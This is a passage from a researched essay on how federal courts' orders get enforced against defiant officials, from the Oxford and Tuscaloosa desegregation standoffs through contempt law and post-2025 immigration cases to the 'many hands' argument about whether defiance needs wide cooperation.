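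The state police made things worse by leaving. Birdsong pulled men off the roadblocks around the campus as early as 6:30, and a little over an hour later Yarbrough ordered the rest to go. When Robert Kennedy complained, Barnett reversed the order and some patrolmen returned. They began to leave again after a marshal's tear gas canister accidentally hit one of them, and 43 patrol cars drove off in a single convoy. Under pressure from the president, Barnett sent Johnson to turn them around. Faubus's withdrawal of the Guard from Central High five years earlier had a similar effect. The patrolmen's absence put Meredith in far more danger than the blocked doorways had. Robert Kennedy and Burke Marshall, the head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, later credited the negotiations with one modest success, keeping the patrolmen from joining the mob.

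The crowd grew to more than 2,000, many of them outsiders. Rioters threw bricks and pipes at the marshals, and after dark some of them fired shotguns, rifles and pistols. The marshals answered with tear gas. They had orders to keep their pistols holstered unless Meredith was in danger, and they fired them only at a fire truck, a fire hose and a speeding driverless car. Somebody shot Paul Guihard, a reporter for a French news agency, in the back at close range. A stray bullet killed Walter Gunter, a 23-year-old jukebox repairman who had come to watch. The Justice Department counted 166 injuries among its officers, 79 of them to marshals, and the Army's first report listed 48 injured soldiers. Estimates of total nonfatal injuries range from 245 to 375.

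Katzenbach put off asking for troops until 8:30. The nearest were at the Oxford armory, where Captain Murry Falkner, a nephew of the novelist William Faulkner, commanded about seventy Mississippi guardsmen. Katzenbach called him at 9:50 and again ten minutes later to ask if he was certain his men were ready. Falkner concluded that federal officials doubted their loyalty. He believed they were segregationists but could not imagine them refusing to follow him.

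The guardsmen drove to the Lyceum through a crowd that threw bricks, lumber and a Molotov cocktail, and something broke three bones in Falkner's arm. The attack removed any doubt about which side the guardsmen were on. Falkner wrote afterward that any man in uniform alone in that mob would have died, so it had become "a matter of self-preservation".

The first regular soldiers reached the Lyceum around 2 a.m., about four hours after their commander received his final order. Robert Kennedy later complained that they took five hours and that the Army had promised two. Scheips finds nothing in the military records to support either figure and blames most of the delay on Kennedy's choices. Kennedy had kept the troops out of Mississippi because their presence "would have destroyed the whole idea of the marshals", and he had not told the Army that Meredith was arriving on Sunday. He admitted in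 1964 that the execution was wrong and that he was responsible for it.

Early on Monday, an escort took Meredith through a back door into the Lyceum, where he registered. Soldiers detained Edwin Walker, the retired general who had commanded at Little Rock and had called for volunteers to come to Mississippi. A grand jury later declined to indict him. By October 2, about 12,000 troops were in the Oxford area, including 2,700 Mississippi guardsmen. Some troops stayed until July 1963, and Meredith graduated that August.

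### Preparing for Wallace

In May 1963 Abrams told the Army's chief of staff that military and civilian agencies had coordinated poorly, intelligence had been inadequate, and troops had reacted dangerously slowly. He wanted the Army to stop improvising and agree on working arrangements with the Justice Department well before the next crisis.

Alabama Governor George Wallace had promised "segregation forever" in his inaugural address in January 1963, and he had pledged to bar Black students from the University of Alabama himself. The university had admitted a Black student once before, in 1956, when Autherine Lucy attended for three days before mobs drove her out and the trustees expelled her. On May 21, 1963, a federal judge ordered the university to admit qualified Black applicants. Vivian Malone and James Hood wanted to enroll on the main campus in Tuscaloosa, and David McGlathery at the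 extension center in Huntsville.

A court order also bound Wallace personally. The University of Alabama's *An Unsuccessful Stand*, which reprints a CBS News report, says that a federal judge ordered him to admit Black students and that he faced contempt and jail. Like Faubus after Davies's injunction, Wallace would be disobeying an order directed at him if he obstructed. Jackson and Lincoln were never under such an order.

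The documented direct contacts between the two sides were mostly unproductive. On April 25 Robert Kennedy and Burke Marshall visited Wallace in Montgomery, where 600 state troopers guarded the capitol and one pushed a billy club into Kennedy's stomach. Wallace recorded the meeting and tried to get Kennedy to say he would use troops. Kennedy insisted that this was up to Wallace. In mid-May the president spoke briefly with Wallace after a speech at Muscle Shoals but did not mention the university.

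The indirect contacts seem to have mattered more. The Justice Department urged Alabama businessmen to pressure the governor. Frank Rose, the university's president, was a middleman between Wallace and the department, according to the University of Alabama. CBS describes "days of tense negotiations" with the administration after the threat of jail. The administration also had an FBI informant's report, dated June 5, that the head of the state police, Colonel Albert Lingo, had talked with the Ku Klux Klan's Grand Dragon in Tuscaloosa, though the informant did not know what they had said. Robert Kennedy believed the Klan had agreed to avoid violence if Wallace barred the door.

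None of this proves there was an agreed script. The Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Stand in the Schoolhouse Door* says the Kennedys knew that Wallace would step aside but not how he would do it. In Scheips's account, officials were less certain. They had heard rumors that Wallace would make his point and leave, but they also feared he would withdraw the state police at a critical moment, as had happened at Oxford. On the eve of registration, they still did not know whether he would seriously resist or only make a show of it.

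The Army prepared for resistance by organizing four task forces, about 26,000 troops including support units, and assigning them to Tuscaloosa, Huntsville, Birmingham and a reserve. On June 6 the National Guard Bureau finished a separate plan to federalize the Alabama Guard, which it kept from state officials. The plan gave the Tuscaloosa mission to Brigadier General Henry Graham, an Alabama guardsman, with 4,412 men. The Army turned down a request from its regional command to monitor local radio traffic and, if necessary, jam the Klan's transmissions, which would have been illegal.

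The university also prepared. John Blackburn, the dean of men, helped get Malone and Hood ready and worked through the day's events with other officials to head off problems. Sarah Healy, the dean of women, who had driven Lucy around campus in her own car in 1956 to shield her from the mob, helped with Malone and Hood's enrollment. Hood later said that he and Malone had registered and received their dormitory assignments before June 11, and that "all we had to do was pay our fees." The university's staff had helped make the plan, whereas the University of Mississippi had learned of the plan for Meredith's arrival an hour or two beforehand.

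State troopers with helmets and gas masks began arriving in Tuscaloosa on June 7. Two days later Wallace ordered Guard units there and telegraphed the president that they would keep order and would not block the students. By early Monday, June 10, he had 1,300 state personnel in the city. He took over an office just inside the door of Foster Auditorium, where the students would register, and had someone mark a line on the ground where he should stand to give the television cameras the best picture.

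Kennedy then decided against sending a large force of marshals, though the reason is unclear. The difficulties at Oxford may have influenced him, and Robert Kennedy later suggested that Rose had warned that Wallace would never step aside for marshals. If he refused to move, the president would federalize the Guard, so that the men confronting Wallace would be Alabamians in uniform.

### June 11, 1963

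Officials did not settle how Katzenbach should approach the door until that morning. The students would come with him to the campus but stay behind, out of sight, while he walked to the auditorium, so that the government could avoid having to charge Wallace with contempt. If Wallace had turned Malone and Hood away at the door, he would plainly have violated the court's order in front of the cameras, and the government would have had to respond. Under this plan, he would turn away only a Justice Department lawyer.

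Local police had sealed the campus, and state troopers kept troublemakers away. Katzenbach, with a federal prosecutor and a marshal, walked up to Wallace, who stood at a lectern behind his line. The Encyclopedia of Alabama says the Alabama National Guard accompanied Katzenbach, but at that hour the guardsmen were still confined to their armory and under Wallace's command.

Katzenbach called attention to a presidential proclamation and asked the governor to step aside. Wallace interrupted with his own. He said the federal government was violating Alabama's sovereignty and cited the Tenth Amendment, which leaves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. Katzenbach remarked that the situation was "scarcely worth this kind of attention" and told Wallace that everyone had known from the start that "the final chapter of this history will be the admission of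 these students". When Wallace would not move, Katzenbach withdrew and sent Malone and Hood to their dormitory rooms on campus while the governor was still guarding the auditorium.

At 1:34 p.m. in Washington, Kennedy federalized all 17,000 members of the Alabama National Guard under Executive Order 11111. The order's title gives its purpose as removing "obstructions of justice" and suppressing "unlawful combinations" in Alabama. The Guard units Wallace had brought to Tuscaloosa stayed there, and those outside Graham's task force came under Graham's command. As in Little Rock, federalizing the Guard left the governor without soldiers. Graham had been training in the field with his division and went to Tuscaloosa to take charge.

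About a hundred guardsmen were in position on the campus by 3:40 p.m., when Katzenbach returned to the auditorium with Malone and Hood. All of them were Special Forces soldiers, because Abrams wanted to impress Wallace and his supporters with the sharpest-looking men available. Their bayonets were fixed but in their scabbards. Graham walked to the door with four carefully chosen, unarmed soldiers, who had orders to push the governor aside as gently as possible if he refused to move. According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama, guardsmen had practiced removing him.

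The historian Culpepper Clark told Alabama Public Radio that the administration took such care because it feared that laying hands on Wallace would force it to arrest him, which could start a constitutional crisis over the Tenth Amendment.

Graham saluted and said, "it is my sad duty to ask you to step aside", adding that the order came from the president. The quotation comes from *Maj. Gen. Graham Opens the Door*, published by the National Guard association NGAUS, which gives him a higher rank than he held. Wallace returned the salute, made a short statement and left. Malone and Hood went in, through a different door according to CBS, and finished registering.

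That night Kennedy described the country's racial tensions on television as "a moral crisis" and outlined the bill that became the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The next day an assassin killed the civil rights leader Medgar Evers in Jackson, Mississippi.

### Whether the statutes covered a man in a doorway

Kennedy relied on the same laws in Oxford and Tuscaloosa, but only Oxford had a riot. Joseph Nunn, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told The Marshall Project (2026) that the Insurrection Act requires an emergency that police and federal officers are "completely unable to handle" without the military. He was objecting to the idea of President Trump sending soldiers to Minneapolis to support immigration enforcement against protests. The Oxford riot easily met his standard. At Tuscaloosa, Kennedy took over the Guard without first trying to enforce the order with a strong force of marshals.

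A critic could fairly say that the government used soldiers to avoid the ordinary course of justice, which would have been to charge Wallace with contempt and arrest him. But that course looked impracticable. Nunn's test assumes that the police are trying to keep order and need help, whereas Wallace commanded the police and, until that afternoon, the Guard. The marshals had 536 men when they faced a similar arrangement at Oxford, and they nearly lost. The statute covers obstruction that makes it "impracticable" to enforce the law through the courts, which describes a governor in Wallace's position reasonably well, even if he isn't violent himself.

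### Defiance or performance

There is a strong case that the Alabama standoff was a performance. Wallace chose his spot for the cameras. The students had rooms and, by Hood's account, had already registered. Bill Jones, Wallace's press secretary, said that avoiding bloodshed in a city with a powerful Klan was one of the governor's main goals, and the state troopers did keep order. Two days later, McGlathery registered at the extension center in Huntsville without an escort. Wallace stayed away, although the same court order was in force there.

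The other view is that Wallace defied the court and lost to superior force. He refused Katzenbach's request, ignored the president's proclamation and left only after he had lost command of the Guard. Officials who had seen Barnett break his promises had good reason not to rely on rumors about Wallace's intentions. Huntsville also fits this view, since by then Wallace had lost once and the federalized Guard had about 500 soldiers in the area.

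These two views can be reconciled. Barnett had asked for drawn revolvers because he wanted his voters to see him overpowered, and Wallace wanted much the same thing, so he needed a president who could and would send soldiers. The confrontation was staged, but its ending depended on real force. The main differences from Oxford were that Wallace kept his police in place and that the federal side was ready before the day began.

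Wallace's conduct that September is the best evidence that his opposition was more than a show. Twenty southern and border school districts, including four in Alabama, were due to desegregate under federal court order. On September 2 Wallace postponed the opening of Tuskegee's schools for a week and sent state troopers to enforce the delay. Birmingham's schools opened on September 4 with two Black students. After a bombing and a riot that night, the school board closed three white schools that were due to desegregate, partly, it said, at Wallace's request. On September 9 Wallace let the public schools open, but his troopers and deputized guardsmen turned Black students away in Birmingham, Mobile and Tuskegee.

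That night all five federal district judges in Alabama joined in an order forbidding Wallace to interfere. He withdrew the troopers and sent 327 guardsmen in their place. On September 10 Kennedy issued another proclamation and executive order and federalized the Guard again. Wallace stepped aside. The Army then ordered the guardsmen Wallace had called out to stay in their armories, which was the main way the federal government enforced the court's order this time.

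The advance planning that opened the schools did not protect Black families from terrorism. On September 15 a bomb at the 16th Street Baptist Church in Birmingham killed four Black children. Martin Luther King Jr. and other Black leaders called for the Army to take over the city. Robert Kennedy replied that he saw no legal basis for sending marshals or regular troops to do that.

President Kennedy said in September that Wallace had known what the federal response would have to be. This seems right. Wallace was willing to obstruct a court as long as he faced only lawyers and court orders, and he gave way each time the president took command of the Guard. The staging in June probably saved lives, but it also meant that he suffered little for his defiance. He avoided a contempt charge that day, won national attention that he later used in four presidential campaigns, and was blocking schools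 again within three months.

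## Contempt of court: what an official risks by disobeying

At Tuscaloosa in 1963, the Justice Department kept the students away from Wallace's door partly to avoid having to charge him with contempt. In Baltimore in 1861, Taney's attachment for contempt never reached General Cadwalader. Federal officials who disobey a court have usually escaped punishment because, after a judge held them in contempt, the judge imposed no penalty or a higher court blocked it.

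### Civil and criminal contempt

Suppose Friday noon passes and Burke, the warden in the hypothetical case, still has Adams in a cell. Adams's lawyer can ask the judge to hold Burke in civil contempt, without involving a prosecutor. The judge tells Burke to explain herself and hears the evidence. Adams's lawyer must show by clear and convincing evidence that Burke disobeyed the order, but not that she meant to. The judge can then fine Burke for each further day she holds Adams, or jail her until she releases him. The judge can also make Burke compensate Adams for his losses.

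Criminal contempt punishes disobedience that has already happened, so Burke would still face a fixed fine or jail term if she released Adams on Saturday. The judge normally starts the case by giving Burke formal notice of the charge. Under Rule 42 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, the judge ordinarily asks the Justice Department to prosecute and must appoint another lawyer if the department declines. The prosecutor has to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that Burke willfully disobeyed a clear order. Burke can insist on a jury if she faces more than six months in jail.

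For both kinds of contempt, the marshals jail the offender and see to the collection of fines, so the executive branch would be enforcing a penalty against itself. Parrillo (2018), in *The Endgame of Administrative Law*, thinks this matters less than it seems to, because marshals routinely carry out court orders and the law protects ordinary deputies from being fired without cause. Parrillo dates the norm that presidents obey court orders to the late nineteenth century, after Merryman and Murphy v. Porter.

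Fining an agency is legally harder than fining Burke. The Constitution forbids drawing money from the treasury unless Congress has appropriated it, and the government claims sovereign immunity, the doctrine that nobody can make it pay without its consent. Parrillo thinks the fine could probably come out of the agency's own budget if a judge overcame the immunity claim.

A higher court can suspend a penalty during an appeal or reverse it. If it throws out the original order, any civil contempt penalty based on that order generally ends too, but a criminal penalty can survive, because people must obey an order while it is in effect. The president can pardon criminal contempt but not civil contempt. In 2017 Trump pardoned Joe Arpaio, an Arizona sheriff whom a judge had convicted of defying an order about immigration detentions. Burke could escape coercive fines by resigning, but not compensation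 or criminal punishment for what she had already done.

A president cannot pardon civil contempt, but its coercive penalties do little about disobedience that has already ended. Criminal contempt can punish past disobedience, but it requires a prosecutor, and the president can pardon the offender.

### The record before 2025

Parrillo studied what happens when a federal agency loses a lawsuit and does not comply. He learned little from published appeals decisions, so he and his assistants searched a database of federal opinions that included trial court opinions. The search returned more than 12,000 results, and in over 650 opinions a judge had considered contempt against a federal agency at all seriously. Almost all dated from after 1945. The team then searched trial courts' docket sheets from about 1990 onward and found more than 1,400 suits, roughly one a week, with a contempt motion or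 similar proceeding against an agency or official. Parrillo also read unpublished orders and briefs for about fifty cases and interviewed about a dozen experienced lawyers.

Judges found an agency or official in contempt in 82 of these suits. In 43 they imposed no penalty or made the government pay only the legal costs of the dispute over compliance. In the other 39 they tried to impose heavier penalties, and 21 of those penalties survived. Many of the 21 were minor, and some punished government lawyers for misconduct during a lawsuit.

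Judges tried thirteen times to fine an agency. Higher courts or similar bodies blocked ten of the fines, sometimes with only hours to spare, and the other three were tiny and unappealed. Four judges jailed a federal agency official or credibly threatened to, and no official spent more than a few hours in custody. The largest personal fine that stuck against an official of a truly disobedient agency was about $6,500 in 2017 dollars, and Parrillo expects that an agency would normally reimburse the official.

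The closest call was in 1951, when the federal appeals court in Washington came within two days of jailing Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce. He had used aggressive tactics to avoid complying with a judgment in a dispute between the government and the owners of a shipping company. The Supreme Court delayed the penalty, and the owners then settled at a large discount. Justice Robert Jackson dissented from the delay, writing that having high officials guilty of contempt "is not wholesome", as the Cato Institute quotes him, and that delay would make the example worse.

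Appeals courts usually blocked penalties on narrow grounds specific to the case, and avoided deciding whether judges may punish federal agencies at all. Parrillo thinks they held back for practical reasons. It is hard to tell who inside a large agency is to blame, jailing its head can disrupt work unrelated to the lawsuit, and a fine can use up money the agency needs to comply. Edward Korman, a federal judge in New York, admitted from the bench, "I don't exactly know how to hold the FDA in contempt". By leaving the legal question open, the appeals courts also preserved a remote threat of penalties.

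Yet Parrillo found that many agencies complied quickly once someone merely asked for a contempt finding. He attributes this to shame. Federal officials work with lawyers, legislators, journalists and other officials who expect them to obey court orders, and a contempt finding marks them as having disobeyed. The Justice Department's lawyers, who represent most agencies in court, appear before the same judges for years and have their own reputations to protect.

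In 1984, William Ruckelshaus, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency, accepted the shame of being held in contempt rather than obey a court order. Judge William Orrick had ordered the agency to issue final limits on radioactive emissions, but its scientific advisers said that the proposed limits had no scientific basis, and Ruckelshaus withdrew them. Orrick called him a "scofflaw", held him in contempt without any penalty, and gave the agency thirty more days. In January 1985 it issued limits higher than what the industry was already emitting, which satisfied the order without changing anything at the plants.

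Parrillo expected officials to feel less shame about disobeying if they saw others do it. He also expected partisanship to weaken that shame. In 2002, when a judge held Interior Secretary Gale Norton in contempt over the government's management of Native American trust money, Representative J. D. Hayworth, a fellow Republican, called the ruling unfair but insisted that Norton took the court's concerns very seriously. Parrillo warned that contempt findings would lose much of their force if a party's members came to dismiss every finding against their own side.

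### How often judges have found disobedience since 2025

The largest count comes from the legal website Lawfare. For *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders*, Pompilio and Wittes (2026) collected immigration cases in which a prisoner had asked for a writ of habeas corpus and a judge had found that the government violated an order. They started with press reports, cases that cited one another, and lists that judges had compiled or demanded. They then used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to write programs that searched every federal docket on CourtListener, a public archive of court records. People read each possible case the programs flagged before adding it to the list. By April 3, 2026, the list had reached 300 cases in twenty judicial districts.

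They counted cases rather than violations, so a case with seven violations appears once. Some violations were trivial. In 143 cases the government missed a filing deadline, sometimes by an hour. In 110 it released a prisoner late or failed to confirm the release. In 49 it moved a prisoner out of the district despite an order, though the docket does not always show whether the order or the move came first. In eight it deported someone whom a judge had ordered it not to remove. In one Minnesota case, the judge issued an order at 10:06 a.m. forbidding the government to move a man out of the state, and it moved him at 2:10 that afternoon.

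Minnesota accounts for 199 of the 300 cases and New Jersey for 57. Immigration agents ran large operations in both states, but the researchers also had better records there. Judge Patrick Schiltz in Minnesota had listed 96 violated orders in 74 cases, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, and later raised the figure to 210 orders in 143 cases. A judge in New Jersey made the government report its own failures, and it listed more than fifty. Some did not appear in the public case files, so a search of dockets elsewhere would have missed similar ones.

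The Associated Press reviewed lawsuits on a wider range of subjects. In the second Trump administration's first fifteen months, trial judges ruled that it was violating an order in at least 31 lawsuits over policies such as mass layoffs, deportations and spending cuts (AP review, published in Fortune, 2026). That was about one in eight of the suits in which courts had at least temporarily blocked the administration. Reporters started with lists from nonpartisan watchdogs, added cases from news coverage and checked them against court records (The Journal, *Takeaways from AP report on Trump administration's defiance of lower court orders*). The AP separately counted more than 250 lapses in individual immigration cases (Particle, *AP Review Finds Extensive Trump Administration Noncompliance With Federal Court Orders*).

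An earlier Washington Post analysis found a much higher rate, 57 of 165 cases, according to The Independent's *What order?*. But the Post counted accusations that officials had resisted an order, including by responding slowly or misstating facts, while the AP counted only rulings that officials had violated one.

These figures are not directly comparable to Parrillo's 82, because a judge can find a violation without holding anyone in contempt. The Lawfare count also leaves out the number of habeas orders the government obeyed. Still, judges found violations 300 times in one kind of case in little more than a year. That is hard to reconcile with the perception of near-universal obedience that Parrillo thought shame depended on.

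His theory has not failed completely. Pompilio and Wittes found that judges got the government to comply in almost every case, usually with a second order or a threat of daily fines. A judge in Minnesota held a Justice Department attorney in contempt because the government had not returned a released man's identification documents. But the cases generally ended once the government complied, and in most of them nobody identified the people responsible. In three other proceedings, judges tried to find out who had made the decision.

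### The flights to El Salvador

On March 15, 2025, James Boasberg, the chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington, temporarily barred the administration from sending groups of Venezuelans to El Salvador under the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law. He also told the government's lawyers in court to have any planes in the air turn around. Two planeloads of men flew on to El Salvador, which locked them up in one of the world's most violent prisons. According to Law & Crime, the government removed 137 men under the act, alleging that they belonged to the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua.

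The administration denies violating either the spoken or the written order. Its lawyers argued that the planes had already left U.S. airspace and that Boasberg had no jurisdiction over them. They have also called the order unclear, and a person can be guilty of criminal contempt only for disobeying a clear order. The Supreme Court vacated the order that April, ruling that the men had sued in the wrong place. Under the rule in Walker v. City of Birmingham, the ruling did not excuse anyone who had disobeyed the order while it was in force.

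Boasberg found probable cause for criminal contempt in April 2025. He then spent more than a year trying to find out who had let the planes continue, while the appeals court repeatedly stopped and restarted the case. In August two Trump-appointed judges granted the government mandamus, an exceptional order from a higher court to a lower judge, and vacated the finding. In November the D.C. Circuit, in *J.G.G., et al. v. Donald J. Trump* (2025), declined to rehear the matter with all its judges. But six of the eleven had favored letting the inquiry continue, according to Law & Crime, so Boasberg resumed it.

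On April 14, 2026, a second three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit stopped Boasberg again, granting mandamus in *In re Donald J. Trump* (2026) and vacating the order with which he had restarted the inquiry. Judge Neomi Rao wrote the opinion, Judge Justin Walker joined her, and Judge Michelle Childs dissented, according to Law & Crime. The panel held that the order officials were accused of disobeying was too ambiguous for criminal contempt and that Boasberg was wrong to seek more facts. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represents the Venezuelans, objected in its *Contempt Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the ruling did more than stop the inquiry, because if the order could not support a charge, Boasberg could not even refer the case to a prosecutor.

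On June 22 the full court threw out the panel's ruling and agreed to hear the case itself (Eakin 2026, *Full DC Circ. To Rehear Halt Of Alien Enemies Contempt Probe*). The judges heard three hours of argument on September 29. Brett Shumate, for the Justice Department, said that investigating crimes is a prosecutor's job and that a trial judge has no authority to do it. Judge Patricia Millett asked whether trial judges may decide if people have committed contempt in front of them, and raised her voice when Shumate would not answer directly (Boston 25 News, *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe*). Judge Cornelia Pillard asked him for reassurance that the executive did not regard court orders as optional. He replied that the department always advises its clients to comply and that it had complied here.

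Parrillo had noticed the same habit in older cases, where agencies always acknowledged a duty to obey even while arguing that courts could not punish them.

The administration says that Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, was responsible for transferring the men. *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Justice Department said at the September argument that Boasberg should refer her for contempt and move on without involving anyone else. This concedes less than it seems to, because the referral would go to the Justice Department, which Todd Blanche now leads as attorney general and where he was the second-ranking official when the planes flew. In Just Security, Marty Lederman argued in June that the evidence would support giving notice of criminal contempt to Blanche and to Emil Bove, then another senior department official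 and now a federal appeals judge, though he doubted that a trial would be the best course. No court has found that either man committed contempt over the flights.

If the Justice Department refused to prosecute, Rule 42 would require Boasberg to appoint someone else. The department disputes that power before Judge April Perry in Chicago, who is examining whether prosecutors misled her in a since-dismissed case against immigration protesters. It has told her that only it can prosecute its own officials for contempt. Perry asked William Baude, a conservative law professor at the University of Chicago, for an independent opinion. He advised her that judges can appoint and supervise outside prosecutors, especially when the executive branch is the one accused. Baude has also defended limits on judicial power, arguing in 2008 that a judgment outside a court's jurisdiction does not bind the president.

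Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Showdown This Week Over Ever Holding the Trump DOJ*, a fiercely critical account, points out that the department has told Boasberg he already has enough information to refer the matter, but has told Perry she has too little information to act on. The cases differ, so both claims could be true, but accepting either would end that judge's inquiry. On December 1, 2026, Talking Points Memo still described Boasberg's inquiry as held up in the appeals court. Nobody has paid a fine or faced trial over the flights.

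### An eleven-hour arrest in Pennsylvania

Nain Vasquez Gonzalez spent more than three years in immigration custody before a federal appeals court found that his detention had become unconstitutionally long and he won his release in the spring of 2026. About two months later, on June 26, immigration agents arrested him again. They asked whether he was another man, did not believe him when he said no, and declined to look at his identification. They held him for about eleven hours.

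The government said in its filings that officers were looking for targets during a nationwide enforcement surge and mistook Gonzalez for one, partly because of facial-recognition software on their phones. An honest mistake can still be civil contempt, because he did not have to prove that anyone meant to disobey.

According to AframNews, which relies partly on Courthouse News Service, officials were late in identifying the arresting officer and did not produce body-camera footage that J. Maureen Kelly, a federal magistrate judge, had ordered them to hand over. One officer said his camera's battery had not been charged. Other people swore statements about events they seemed to have no direct knowledge of. Kelly wrote that the government was either trying to obscure the arrest or unable to keep records, operate its equipment and follow court directions.

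On October 26, 2026, in Gonzalez v. Oddo, Kelly held three officials in civil contempt: Attorney General Blanche, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, and John Rife, who directs the Philadelphia field office of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). She ordered them to pay Gonzalez's legal fees and related costs. A fine meant to force his release would have been pointless, since he had already been free for four months.

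The reports do not suggest that Blanche or Mullin knew about the arrest. Kelly named them because they head the departments responsible. The officers who arrested Gonzalez were not among the three people named. Parrillo would count the penalty as no penalty at all. Awards of this kind usually come out of an agency's budget, and they cover the cost of litigating the violation but don't compensate the prisoner for it. The largest he found, about $625,000 in the Native American trust case, was less than a ten-thousandth of the Interior Department's annual budget. On Parrillo's theory, publicity is what hurts officials, and Kelly's ruling did put three names on the public record.

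### Rearrests outside the gate in Colorado

Ramon Quintero Alvarez came to the United States from Mexico with his mother more than thirty years ago and lives in Wyoming with two American-born sons. ICE had held him since February 2026. When the U.S. attorney's office failed to justify the detention by the deadline, Judge Charlotte Sweeney ordered his release. On October 27 officers returned his belongings and let him walk into a public area outside the detention center, where they arrested him again within moments.

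Earlier in 2026 Judge Chang had worried that marshals might arrest people whom a court had just released. In Colorado, ICE officers did this as a policy. At least 18 people in the state had either been detained too long or been similarly rearrested within six weeks, according to KUNC's *ICE 'made a mockery of court orders' in Colorado, federal judge says*.

Sweeney questioned the officials under oath. Nichole Black, an assistant director of the local ICE office, testified on November 4 that her supervisor had given her "a direct order" that she could detain people again if they had "some type of criminality". She knew that a judge had ordered the release but believed that letting a man step outside for a moment was enough to obey, according to RadarOnline's *Trump's ICE Caught Defying Federal Judge as Ruling Exposes Secretive Rearrest Policy* (2026). An assistant director also admitted that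 she had not read the orders, if Pravda.ru's *Judge Sweeney Holds ICE in Civil Contempt for Re-Arresting Released Detainees* (2026) is right. That article gets the date of the ruling wrong, but it summarizes Colorado Public Radio, which had covered the case.

Black's supervisor, acting director Nathan Rasper, testified on November 9 that he thought he had a duty to make lawful arrests, that federal statutes still let ICE arrest certain immigrants after a judge released them, and that he had heard of a policy in Minnesota allowing such arrests.

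The government's legal argument is plausible in some cases. An order to release Quintero Alvarez did not protect him from arrest permanently, and something new, such as a crime, might have justified arresting him again. But officers who wait on the sidewalk to rearrest a man have no new reason, and if they could do that, a release order would have almost no effect. Sweeney wrote that the practice "made a mockery of court orders" and that Black's explanation must "shock any reader". On November 18 she ruled that Black and the officials Quintero Alvarez had sued had been in contempt until November 9.

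Sweeney imposed no fine, because Rasper had testified that ICE had abandoned the practice and issued instructions to release the people it had caught that way. By his account the practice began on October 27, so it lasted about two weeks and ended before Sweeney held anyone in contempt. Tim Macdonald of the Colorado ACLU questioned whether so many violations could have happened without direction from higher up. Sweeney took no further action once the practice had stopped, so her ruling did not settle who in Minnesota, or above it, had approved it.

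## Does defying a court need the cooperation of many people?

Nichole Black said a direct order from her supervisor was enough to persuade her that she could detain people whom a judge in Colorado had just freed. Many people expect defiance to be harder. Their reasoning, known as the many-hands argument, is that a president or governor who defies a court needs many others to cooperate, and any of them may refuse.

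### Two ideas with similar names

The argument is strongest when the defiance is large and has to last. Suppose a president wants to keep holding ten thousand prisoners whom judges have ordered released. Wardens like Burke must keep the doors locked, clerks must maintain the files, and budget officers must continue paying for the beds. Government lawyers must defend the detentions in court, and marshals must ignore the judges' attachments. As Morrison and Pildes pointed out, all of them must decide again each day whether to cooperate.

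These people have their own reasons to refuse. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, list three: the law protects federal employees who refuse to break it, a later administration may prosecute those who went along, and officials have political and moral commitments that may differ from the president's. An official who obeys can still tell Congress or the press, which is how the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison. Quiet delay can also be effective. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says officials who "refuse or slow-roll" plainly unlawful orders help keep a government accountable.

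In his 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase "problem of many hands" to describe the difficulty of saying who is morally responsible for a government's decisions when so many officials contribute to them. The many-hands argument is about whether a wrong can happen at all, rather than how to assign blame afterward.

A leader who needs more people faces more possible refusals, but each person also has a smaller part and a better excuse. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) examines the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." He observes that this is often true in organizations, where one person can usually replace another. But he rejects the excuse because it would apply to each person in turn, leaving nobody responsible. Thompson is right about the ethics, but an officer at Burke's detention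 center may still find the excuse comforting.

### An illustration with twenty people

Defying a court can be much harder if a leader cannot replace people who refuse to cooperate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that defying an order takes 20 people, none of whom can be replaced, and that each independently cooperates with probability 0.95. The chance that all 20 cooperate is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. The leader would fail almost two times in three, even though 19 of the 20 would cooperate on average.

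Now suppose the leader can replace anyone who refuses, but only once per post, and each replacement is just as likely to cooperate as the first person. A post stays empty only if both people refuse, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. The chance of filling all 20 posts is then 0.9975²⁰, or about 95 percent. Replacement helps much less when people are more reluctant.

| Chance that each person cooperates | Everyone cooperates, no replacements | Every post filled, one replacement allowed |
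|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 36 percent | 95 percent |
| 80 percent | 1 percent | 44 percent |
| 50 percent | about one in a million | 0.3 percent |

A leader can therefore work around a few scattered objectors but not widespread reluctance. Dismissing half the Marshals Service, for example, would leave too few marshals to do the work.

The model's most serious flaw is treating each decision as independent, when people watch one another. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, summarizes the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. They may also gather the senior generals, declare that everyone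 in the room has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

If all 20 people in the illustration copied whoever decided first, the leader would succeed 95 percent of the time without replacing anybody. In the other 5 percent, nobody would cooperate, and replacements who copied the rest would refuse too. Imitation thus makes it possible for everyone to refuse, but makes a lone refusal less likely. An officer who thinks his colleagues will obey has little reason to risk his job, and he may never learn that they thought the same about him.

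The model also assumes that the leader needs all 20 people to act. In Davidson's example, a tenth of an army can carry out a coup if the other soldiers do nothing because they don't know how many of their comrades oppose it. Defying a court can require even less, because a court often orders officials to change something, and they can defy it by carrying on as before. Burke's officers can keep Adams in his cell by working an ordinary shift. The many-hands argument is stronger for a policy that needs new work every day, such as flying prisoners abroad.

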